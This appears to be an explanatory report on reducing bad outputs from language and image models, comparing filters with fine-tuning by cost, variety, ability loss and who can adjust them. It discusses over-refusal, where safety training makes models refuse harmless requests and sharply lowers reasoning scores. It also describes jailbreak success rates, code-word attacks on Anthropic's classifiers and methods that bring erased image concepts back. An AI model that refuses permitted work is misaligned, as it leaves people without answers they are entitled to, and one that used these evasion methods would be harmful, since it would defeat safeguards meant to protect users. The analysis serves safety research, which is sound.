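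For a perfect yes-or-no judge, ln r(x) is zero for good outputs and minus infinity for bad ones. In practice, developers use a finite penalty. If a good output gets a reward of 0 and a bad one gets −c, the optimal distribution multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^(−c/β).

| c/β | Bad rate left, from 10% | Bad rate left, from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 77% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 55% |
| 5 | 0.07% | 5.7% |
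| 10 | 0.0005% | 0.04% |

With c/β = 5, for example, odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 1,336. An imperfect filter also multiplies the odds by a constant, so this penalty has the same effect as a filter whose constant is about 1/148.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the original model gives every output some probability, so does the KL-regularised optimum. The paper presents this as a guarantee against collapse, but the result also means that no finite penalty reduces the probability of a faulty output to zero.

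Alignment fine-tuning can leave every strategy possible and still greatly reduce variety. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower bound on the share of the best-rewarded strategy that approaches 1 when the reward gap is large relative to β. If a strategy starts with 10% of the probability and its reward is at least 5β higher than any other's, it ends with at least 94%, and all the other strategies share less than 6%.

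Because all clean church pictures earn the same reward, a developer can make the watermark penalty as large as they like without changing the optimal mix of clean pictures. But scaling up a graded quality score to suppress the worst outputs also concentrates probability on the best.

### Why trained models miss the target

A real network may be unable to represent the distribution P*. Suppose half of the church model's clean pictures show brick churches and half show wooden ones, and that training can reach only two new states. In one, the model still generates both kinds, has a watermark rate of 2%, and diverges from the original by 0.06 nats. In the other, it generates only clean pictures of brick churches and diverges from the original by 0.81 nats.

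The total loss, in units of β, is the divergence plus c/β times the bad rate. With c/β = 20, the loss is 0.46 for the varied model and 0.81 for the brick-only model, so training should keep both brick and wooden churches. With c/β = 50, the varied model's loss rises to 1.06 and the brick-only model's is lower, so a developer who asked only for fewer watermarks gets a model that no longer produces wooden churches.

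*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this mechanism in general. It predicts qualitatively that when the network cannot represent the filtered distribution, lowering β makes training concentrate the model on fewer and fewer valid outputs. If this is right, the KL penalty preserves variety only while β is reasonably large.

The direction of the divergence contributes to the problem. Training minimises KL(P‖P*), which is large when the model produces things the target excludes but fairly small when the model leaves out part of the target. The brick-only model's divergence from the filtered distribution is only 0.69 nats in this direction, but it is infinite in the other direction, KL(P*‖P), because the model never draws a wooden church. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that standard reinforcement learning uses the first direction because it needs only samples from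 the model being trained, while the second is intractable to compute.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame this choice for the loss of diversity in language models trained to reason. They start from an explicit filtered target that excludes incorrect answers and preserves the relative probabilities of correct ones. They train towards it with a family of measures that range between the two directions, so a developer can choose how much precision to trade for diversity.

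Optimisation is also imperfect, because reinforcement learning learns from the outputs it samples and so gets little information about rare faults. If 0.1% of a model's answers to a prompt are bad and training samples 100 answers, there is a 90% chance that none of them is bad. Any correction to the model's answers to that prompt must then come from training on other prompts. This may partly explain why Angell and colleagues could still find harmful answers from safety-trained models by sampling thousands of times.

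The KL penalty is harder to apply to diffusion models because the exact probability of a finished image is impractical to compute, while that of a finished text can be computed from a language model. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers either drop the penalty or apply it to the whole sequence of denoising steps. According to work the paper cites, dropping the penalty makes large-scale training unstable, and applying it to the whole sequence gives poorer results.

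### Filtered outputs as training data

Anil and colleagues avoid the calculation by combining filtering with fine-tuning. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer draws outputs from the original model, filters them, and trains the model on those that pass.

The method rests on an old result. If the system accepts each draw with probability

e^((R(x) − R_max)/β)

where R_max is an upper limit on the reward, the accepted outputs follow P* exactly. With R(x) = β ln r(x) and R_max = 0, this probability is simply r(x), the acceptance rule of the filter. When β is small, hardly any draws pass, so developers often keep a fixed share instead, such as the ten highest-scoring of every hundred.

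Anil and colleagues prove that these other selection rules also solve a KL-regularised problem, but with a different reward. If a rule accepts x with probability a(x), the accepted outputs are distributed in proportion to p(x)a(x), which is the optimum for the reward β ln a(x). The developer therefore gets training data from a KL-regularised optimum without computing a KL divergence.

Training on the accepted data also changes which mistakes are penalised most. For text, ordinary next-token training on these samples reduces KL(P*‖P), which penalises omissions. This pushes the model strongly to keep producing the wooden churches, but only weakly to stop producing the last few watermarks.

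In one experiment, Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model that generates small molecules, using only molecules that passed a yes-or-no stability test and counting identical ones once. The share of the model's molecules that were stable rose from 90.5% to 90.8%, a difference close to the margin of error.

A modified version did better, producing 92.6% stable molecules with a ninth as many samples. It trains the network only on the noisier early steps of generation and uses the original model for the rest. A noisy draft is weaker evidence of whether the result will be good, but the early steps are easier to learn. The share of unstable molecules still fell only from 9.5% to 7.4%, although every molecule selected for training was stable. A filter using the same test would have passed no unstable molecules and needed about 1.1 draws for each molecule it passed.

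The gains were larger when the standard was a graded score. For Stable Diffusion 2, the standard was VQAScore, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Training on the top ten of every hundred pictures raised the average on the training prompts from 66.9 to 70.5, and the modified version reached 71.9. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, scored 65.7, slightly below the original model. Because VQAScore was both the training reward and the measure of success, part of the improvement may come from pictures that it scores too highly.

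### Prompts outside the training set

The derivation of P* applies to one prompt at a time. A fine-tuned model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts changes its answers to others in ways the formula does not predict. A filter scores each output separately, whatever the prompt, although its judge may also be less accurate on unfamiliar material.

Developers usually want a correction to carry over to prompts outside the training set, because they cannot train on everything users will ask. This happened in Anil and colleagues' experiment, where the average score on GenEval, a set of prompts not used in training, rose from 73.5 to 79.9, and to 81.0 with the modified version.

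Corrections can also fail to carry over to new prompts. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reviews methods for removing unwanted concepts from image models and finds that many depend on the prompts used in training, so a similar or deliberately disguised prompt can bring the concept back. Emergent misalignment is the opposite problem, in which narrow training changes behavior well beyond the training task. A developer therefore has to measure the bad rate again after fine-tuning, on prompts unlike those in the training set.

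### Teaching a model to follow instructions

Full alignment training removes bad outputs and also turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Korbak notes in his thesis that large models learn during pre-training to infer what people mean, but typically need further training to become helpful assistants.

Filtering is a poor substitute for alignment fine-tuning. If a pre-trained model gives a direct and useful answer in one draw out of 1,000, even a perfect filter would need 1,000 draws on average for each request. If the filter instead accepted 1% of bad outputs and rejected 10% of good ones, only about 8% of the answers it accepted would be useful. After fine-tuning, the model can give a useful answer on the first draw, and the same change helps with nearly every request.

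In theory, KL-regularised training depends on the original model just as heavily. P* only reweights outputs that p can already produce, and moving all the probability onto that one draw in 1,000 requires a divergence of 6.9 nats. Reinforcement learning would also rarely sample a good answer to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because people supply the good answers, including ones the original model was unlikely to write. This helps explain why RLHF normally starts from a model that can already follow a user's questions.

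### How concept erasure works

Concept erasure uses fine-tuning to handle image prompts for which a filter would reject almost every output. If an operator bans pictures in the style of Van Gogh, nearly every picture the model generates for "a painting by Van Gogh" violates the ban. *VisualErase* (2026) describes many existing methods as redirecting such prompts towards alternative concepts.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD, which needs only the name of the concept. It trains a copy of the model while the original supplies the training targets. As *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) sets out, the copy learns to respond to the concept's name with the noise estimate

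ε(no prompt) − η [ε(concept) − ε(no prompt)]

where η is the strength of the correction. This is negative guidance built into the weights.

The target differs from the filtered distribution for the same prompt. Treating the noise estimates as gradients, as in classifier guidance, the copy aims at a distribution proportional to

p(x) / p(concept | x)^η

where p(x) is the model's distribution without any prompt. The result should be an ordinary picture of some kind, with pictures that resemble the concept made less likely. Filtering would instead select from whatever the model drew for the Van Gogh prompt.

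In ESD, the substitute emerges from training. According to *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025), other methods name one, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh", but substitutes chosen manually or at random often damage unrelated concepts. The paper's method, S-GRACE, looks for a substitute close in meaning to the banned concept. It also alternates between searching for inputs that still produce the banned concept and training the model against them, much as Redwood did with its judge.

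Yin and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ordinary prompts and with prompts that the UnlearnDiffAtk attack had optimised to bring back the banned content. The figures are the share of pictures in which a classifier found that content.

| Concept | Prompts | Original model | ESD | S-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Ordinary | 92.3% | 14.0% | 2.1% |
| Nudity | Attack | 100% | 80.0% | 12.7% |
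| Van Gogh | Ordinary | 80.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Van Gogh | Attack | 100% | 36.0% | 0% |
| Illegal activity | Ordinary | 37.8% | 29.0% | 12.2% |
| Illegal activity | Attack | 96.9% | 85.0% | 73.5% |

A well-defined style seems easier to erase than a broad category such as illegal activity, which can appear in many unrelated forms. The attack success rates of zero for Van Gogh's style come from 50 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that another attack succeeds against S-GRACE. A low attack success rate also means little without checking that the model can still generate ordinary images. When Yin and colleagues removed the part of the training that preserves other concepts, attacks on the nudity ban never succeeded, but the model could no longer generate coherent images.

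### Whether the concept is gone

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that ESD removes a concept permanently, so that even a user with the weights cannot get around it. Later tests contradict this. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included two of ESD's inventors, distinguishes two ways erasure could work. In avoidance, the model can still draw the concept but no longer does so when prompted. In destruction, training has made pictures of the concept unlikely in general.

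They erased ten kinds of object and three art styles with seven methods, then tried to bring each concept back. One test searched for an input embedding, the numerical form of a word, that produces the concept. In a second, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. A third added extra noise during sampling and kept the best of several attempts.

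| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised embedding | Finishing a draft | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD, prompt layers only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| ESD, whole denoising network | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

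The figures are the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. All seven methods look successful on ordinary prompts. UCE, which edits the layers that connect the prompt to the picture, and both versions of ESD behave like avoidance. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make pictures of the concept less likely, comes closest to destruction but damages unrelated concepts more.

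The tests differ in how much they prove. A draft from the original model may already contain the outline of a church, so an edited model that finishes it has not necessarily kept the concept. Extra noise gives the model no such hint. Lu and colleagues also report that replacing the usual deterministic sampler with a standard random one brought the concept back in 13% to 20% of pictures for UCE and the two versions of ESD, so models edited with these methods could clearly still generate it.

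In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for traces of the erased concept. They compared the original and edited models on matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog, and used sparse autoencoders to find features whose response to the concept had weakened. They then added a fixed pattern, computed from the original model's responses, to the edited model's activity as it generated new scenes.

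The researchers' automatic detectors found that the erased concept returned in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method. These included 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for art styles and copyrighted characters or logos. The totals are probably too high, because they count the better of two versions of the test and the researchers had reused some test scenes while developing it. In a fresh test of one combination, cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none of 48 when the researchers added a random pattern. Some detections were only of fragments, such as cat fur without a cat.

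The added pattern contains information about the concept and can produce the concept even when the prompt does not mention it. A cat in the picture might therefore come from the added pattern, and Shi and colleagues leave open how much of the concept the edited models had kept.

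## What each approach costs in labels, computing, quality and variety

Fine-tuning costs money up front, but the corrected model is usually as cheap to run as the original. A filter can be cheap to build, but the operator pays to judge every output and replace the rejected ones for as long as the service runs. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's abilities and make its outputs less varied, while a filter withholds some good outputs.

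### The break-even point

Let F be the extra up-front cost of fine-tuning compared with building a filter, c the cost of generating one output, and j the cost of judging it. A filter with acceptance rate A needs 1/A draws on average for each output it delivers, so each delivered output costs (c + j) / A. The fine-tuned model delivers each output for c. The total costs are equal after

N = F / [(c + j) / A − c]

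delivered outputs. Filtering is cheaper below that number and fine-tuning above it.

Suppose that fine-tuning costs an extra $10,000, generating an output costs $0.002 and judging it costs $0.00002. The judge from the earlier example, which misses 5% of bad outputs and rejects 10% of good ones, accepts 81.5% of outputs when 10% of them are bad. Each delivered output then costs about $0.00248 with the filter, which is $0.00048 more than with the fine-tuned model. The total costs are equal at about 21 million delivered outputs. A service that delivers 100,000 outputs a day would reach that number in about seven months, and one that delivers 10 million a day would reach it in two days.

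Redrawing accounts for about 95% of the filter's extra cost in this example, so the acceptance rate affects that cost far more than the judge's price does. If the bad rate rises to 90%, the acceptance rate falls to 13.5% and the break-even point falls to about 770,000 outputs. If the operator refuses after a rejection instead of redrawing, the judge is the only extra cost, and the break-even point rises to 500 million requests. But at the original bad rate of 10%, 18.5% of requests would then get no output.

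The operator has to pay for fine-tuning again whenever the base model or the standard changes. With a new version every three months, the service with 100,000 outputs a day delivers only about 9 million outputs per version, so filtering stays cheaper. The operator also has to retrain the judge when the standard changes. The judge may not need retraining for a new base model, but the operator still has to measure its errors on that model's outputs.

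The formula applies when both approaches leave an acceptable bad rate and the fine-tuned model needs no filter. If fine-tuning lowers the bad rate from 10% to 1% but the operator keeps the filter, the acceptance rate rises only from 81.5% to 89.2%, because the judge still rejects a tenth of the good outputs. Fine-tuning then saves about $0.00021 per delivered output, so recovering the $10,000 takes 47 million outputs.

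Computing can be a small part of the cost of fine-tuning. In *ImageReFL*, Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 in about 9 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, and the larger Stable Diffusion XL in about 40 hours. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 safety examples in ten minutes, using eight Nvidia H200 processors. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, these runs would cost about $27, $120 and $4. In the example above, fine-tuning would pay for itself after 250,000 outputs if $120 were the whole cost, but the cost also includes preparing data, trial runs and evaluation.

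### Labels and evaluation

Filtering and fine-tuning may need the same labels, since reinforcement learning usually uses a judge too. People usually take longer to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning than to give yes-or-no labels. A judge for a narrow visual fault can need very few labels; labelling for the watermark judge took three minutes.

Broader standards need more data, but people don't have to write all of it. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained judges to recognise requests for help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 prompts that language models had generated from written rules. Half of the prompts were harmful and half were harmless. The harmful test set had about 6,500 prompts, including 2,500 from people who had tried to break an earlier system.

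Evaluation can take more labels than training. If people check n random outputs and find no bad ones, they can be 95% confident that the bad rate is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 300 outputs to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Yoon and colleagues trained their watermark judge on about 180 labels but measured the results on 2,500 pictures.

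A judge's miss rate is harder to measure when bad outputs are rare, because the test needs a sample of them. If 1% of outputs are bad, people would have to label about 30,000 random outputs to find 300 bad ones. An operator who fine-tunes can measure the new rate of bad outputs directly, but also has to test whether the model has become worse at anything else and repeat those tests after each revision.

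### Delay

Fine-tuning normally adds no delay, but a filter that waits for the complete output prevents a chatbot from showing its answer while generating it. Redrawing rejected outputs adds further delay. With an acceptance rate of 81.5%, 18.5% of requests need at least a second draw and 3.4% need at least a third. Generating several outputs at once can shorten the wait, but it uses computing on some outputs that aren't needed.

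A system can also judge the text as the model generates it and stop the answer when the score gets too high. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a separate judge delays each piece of output by at least one pass through the judge's network. A judge that reads only the prompt can run alongside the main model and need not delay the first word. If the system judges text during generation, the user may have read part of an answer before the system blocks it.

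### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published figures on the overhead of filters designed for a large commercial service. These filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are trained on synthetic examples that Claude helps generate from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit recipes for mustard, for example, but forbid recipes for mustard gas. The classifiers mainly guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

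Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. An earlier prototype had refused too many harmless queries to be practical.

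At $0.002 per output, a 23.7% increase adds about $0.00047 per request, so a $10,000 fine-tune would break even after about 21 million requests. The classifiers add this cost even though the system refuses instead of redrawing. But Claude had already been through safety training when 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded, so the classifiers were used in addition to fine-tuning.

The 2025 system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers, which attackers could exploit by getting the model to use code words. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless unless it is read with the prompt that uses those words for dangerous chemicals. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the prompt and answer together. This made successful attacks rarer but increased the computing needed for classification by half.

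They then lowered the cost with a two-stage design:

1. A linear probe checks every conversation. It calculates a weighted sum of the internal activity that Claude produces anyway while generating an answer, so it adds almost no computing.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model judges the conversation as well. The system combines the two scores and decides whether to block the answer.

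The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. It can tolerate many false alarms, because a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but does not cause a refusal. If the first stage adds C₁ to the computing for a request, the second adds C₂, and a share s of requests reaches the second, the average increase is C₁ + sC₂. For example, if the probe adds 0.1%, the second judge adds 25%, and 5.5% of requests reach it, the total is about 1.5%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the figure at roughly 1% if the system is applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

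The two-stage design explains only part of the saving. Before adding the probe, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a two-stage system from two separate language models. It used 5.4 times less computation than the single judge, but the newer model in its second stage would have cut computation threefold on its own.

Two stages can also let more harmful answers through, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful conversations and the second catches 95% of those, the system blocks only about 90%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a slightly weaker first stage could help an attacker considerably.

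| System | Cost of classifiers (2025 design = 100) | Share of traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judges for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One judge for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, both separate models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The figures come from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. They estimated the final system's refusal rate from a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means that the classifiers score conversations without blocking them. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing this system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The drop in the table is smaller, about a third, because the researchers' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final system refused slightly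 more traffic than the two before it, which used more computing.

The security result is uncertain because testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and a second would have doubled the rate. Outside groups, including the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, attacked various versions of the system. But Anthropic, which developed the system, also produced the published results, so independent figures would be more convincing.

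### What fine-tuning costs in ability

Researchers call the loss of ability caused by alignment training an alignment tax, or a safety tax when the training concerns safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training. If the score stays the same or rises, there is no tax.

The idea predates InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI's early instruction-following model trained with RLHF. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces it to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues. Later, Lin and colleagues found that RLHF made language models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Merging models worked best of the remedies they tested.

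Huang, Hu and colleagues reported some of the largest recent losses after giving safety training to s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They used two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain gives longer reasoning for each.

| | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average of the three |
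|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

AIME and MATH-500 are sets of maths problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions. DirectRefusal removed almost all the harmful answers but halved the model's average score on these tests, leaving it below the 40.8% it averaged before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score much less but left nearly a third of the answers harmful.

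The size of the loss with DirectRefusal probably reflects its training data, which contained no ordinary questions and taught a habit of short, fixed reasoning that would hurt on a hard maths problem. Mixing in ordinary problems might make the loss much smaller. The same safety data affected other models differently. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only one point on GPQA, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

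Other results also suggest that the tax depends on the model and the method. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) measured performance on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with alignment switched off and at a strong setting. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 65.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 57.0% to 54.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The same training improved both models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

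*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) claims to avoid the safety tax by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones. Another method freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness* defines the tax as inevitable, while another survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The variation between models and methods supports the second view.

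### Loss of variety in language models

An early study of RLHF by Kirk and colleagues found that it made a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured when in training this happens. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Olmo 3, whose developers released its weights after each stage of training. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they generated 16 answers and calculated how much they differed in meaning.

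The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pre-trained model's diversity. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

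Supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity the most, especially in the reasoning version, whose training answers came from only two other models. The chat version's supervised fine-tuning started from the reasoning version's weights but drew on more varied sources, and it typically recovered about 40% of the lost diversity.

The versions trained only by reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, yet they kept 93% of the diversity on average. The theoretical result that maximising reward leads to a single output applies only at the optimum, which practical training may never come close to. But these versions were also much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems compared with 93% for the reasoning version.

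Some loss of diversity is desirable because it comes from removing wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured the loss again using only correct answers. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained. On the maths tasks, 57% to 64% remained. On the programming tasks, 38% remained for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. A perfect filter on the pre-trained model would also remove the wrong answers, but without narrowing the range of correct ones.

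Users may accept less variety if the answers are better. On a story-writing task, diversity fell by about 63%, but an automatic judge preferred the trained models' stories to the pre-trained model's more than 97% of the time. The loss is harder to justify on questions where people reasonably disagree. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the reasoning version's diversity fell by 78%. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model can lose diversity overall without losing it among its high-quality answers.

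These models went through full post-training, which also taught them to follow instructions and reason. The results therefore do not show how much variety a model would lose if a developer trained it only to stop producing one kind of bad output.

### Loss of variety in image models

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on FLUX.1-dev in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. Their benchmark has 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, styles, layouts, or lighting and colour effects. One of its scores, style coverage, is higher when the model produces a wider range of artistic styles. The training reward was HPS-v2.1, a model of human preferences that tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures.

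| Model | Reward score | Style coverage | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.663 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.517 |
| Flow-GRPO with a second reward | 0.343 | 0.133 | 0.636 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.636 |

Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised the reward score but reduced style coverage by three quarters. It also lowered the score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures match their prompts. A second reward for matching the prompt prevented much of this damage. D²-Align, the researchers' method, first learns a correction for the reward model's bias and then trains on the corrected reward. Its style coverage was higher than the original model's, so fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce variety, although the researchers tested it on their own benchmark.

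An operator can also recover some variety at sampling time. Sorokin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5's original weights for the first 10 of 40 denoising steps, when the picture's composition forms, and the fine-tuned weights for the other 30. This raised a measure of variety among pictures for the same prompt from 0.172 to 0.220, while the reward score fell only from 37.8 to 36.8. For Stable Diffusion XL, using the original weights for the first half of sampling raised the same measure from 0.153 to 0.232. Keeping both sets of weights available requires more memory.

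### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Concept erasure can make a model worse at drawing things that resemble the erased concept. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They used 5,056 prompts that describe everyday objects, alone or with a size, colour and material, such as "a small red wooden car". If the erased concept is "car", the model should stop drawing red cars but still draw buses.

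An image classifier recognised the requested object in about 92% of the original model's images. After erasure, it recognised objects that were not meant to be erased only 53% to 67% of the time. Accuracy was lowest for objects close in meaning to the erased one. The erased concepts still appeared in 23% to 34% of cases.

These rates are much higher than those in Lu and colleagues' tests with ordinary prompts, probably because erasing a concept does not reliably erase its variations. When Saha and colleagues erased a broad category such as "vehicle", narrower prompts such as "car" brought it back more than 80% of the time in six categories. Erasure also moved attributes to the wrong object. For example, a model that could no longer draw a blue couch might produce a blue potted plant instead.

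Some methods were worse than others at both removing the target concept and preserving other objects. UCE left the erased concept in 30% of cases and kept 67% accuracy on the other objects, while ESD left it in 33% and kept 54%. More thorough erasure therefore does not fully explain the damage to other objects.

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that methods without training, which leave the weights unchanged and edit only the affected parts of a picture, can also weaken similar concepts. A filter on finished pictures cannot damage the model's ability to draw a bus, but it will still withhold pictures of buses if its judge misclassifies them as cars.

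### What a filter withholds

A filter lowers quality mainly by rejecting good outputs. If the system then generates a replacement, users may not notice the rejection, as in Redwood's test with stories. If it refuses instead, each false rejection leaves someone without an answer, even though the operator has already paid to generate some or all of it.

Both drawbacks can fall mainly on a few topics. A service that refuses 0.05% of a million daily requests refuses 500 a day. If all 500 concerned a subject that makes up 0.5% of traffic, one in ten requests about that subject would be refused. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate judges did. Chemists and biologists may therefore have a much larger share of their requests refused than the average user does.

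Redrawing hides a similar loss, as with the churches that have noticeboards. If 10% of clean pictures show a noticeboard and the judge wrongly rejects half of those but no other clean pictures, noticeboards will appear in only 5.3% of the clean pictures it accepts. An operator who measures only the remaining watermarks will miss this, and so also needs to measure the false rejection rate separately for different kinds of good output.

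Fine-tuning a model on refusals can also make it refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (over-refusal). A separate judge's threshold is easier to adjust, but loosening it to reject fewer good outputs also lets more bad ones through.

### Comparing the losses at the same bad rate

A fair comparison would apply both approaches to the same model and adjust the filter's threshold until both had the same bad rate. Huang, Hu and colleagues did not test a filter, Anthropic's researchers compared classifier systems with one another, and Saha and colleagues compared erasure methods. None of these experiments shows which approach loses less at the same bad rate.

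The published figures imply how accurate a filter would have to be to match fine-tuning. DirectRefusal reduced the share of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%. To match that, a filter that replaced each rejected answer with a refusal could miss only 1.3% of harmful answers. It would have to reject 49% of correct answers to maths and science questions to lower the reasoning score as much as DirectRefusal did. A filter equivalent to SafeChain would miss 51% of harmful answers and reject 11% of correct answers to those questions.

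A judge that can recognise harmful answers should rarely mistake a maths solution for one, so a filter would probably lose less ability than either kind of training in this experiment. Matching DirectRefusal's bad rate would be harder. A training method that avoided most of the safety tax would also greatly reduce the filter's advantage.

A filter could similarly match UCE, a concept-erasure method, in Saha and colleagues' tests while missing 32% of pictures that contained the banned object and rejecting 27% of the correct pictures of other objects. An image classifier that recognises everyday objects should easily do better. But a user whose picture it blocked would receive nothing, while the edited model would still return a picture of some kind. Testing this would also require a separate classifier to score the results, because a filter scored by its own classifier would look perfect.

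## Who can adjust or remove the correction

Operators usually adjust a correction over time because standards change and customers want different things, and some people want to remove it. Filters and fine-tuning also differ in who can adjust them, how quickly, and for which users, and in who can remove them.

### Changing a filter and changing the weights

A filter is part of the service that runs the model, so the service's operator can change the threshold, check the new error rates on stored examples, and have the new setting in use within a day. The operator can also set different thresholds for different customers while using the same model and judge. For the church model, a calendar publisher might receive only pictures that score above 0.99, while an architect who doesn't mind a smudge receives everything above 0.5.

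Training new weights can be quick too. Huang, Hu and colleagues needed only ten minutes for their safety training. New weights take longer to test than a new filter threshold, because they can change any answer the model gives, not only which outputs pass.

A correction in a model's weights normally applies to everyone who uses them. An operator can keep several versions of the model for different customers, but the number of versions grows quickly with the number of optional corrections. Three filters that can each be turned on or off give eight combinations from one model. Offering the same choice through ordinary fine-tuning could take eight sets of weights, and someone would have to train and test each one.

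An operator can also reverse filtering more easily than fine-tuning. Switching off a filter restores the original model exactly, whereas undoing fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict filters. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those filters lifted and was available only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers the same model with the biology and chemistry filters removed but the cybersecurity filters still on.

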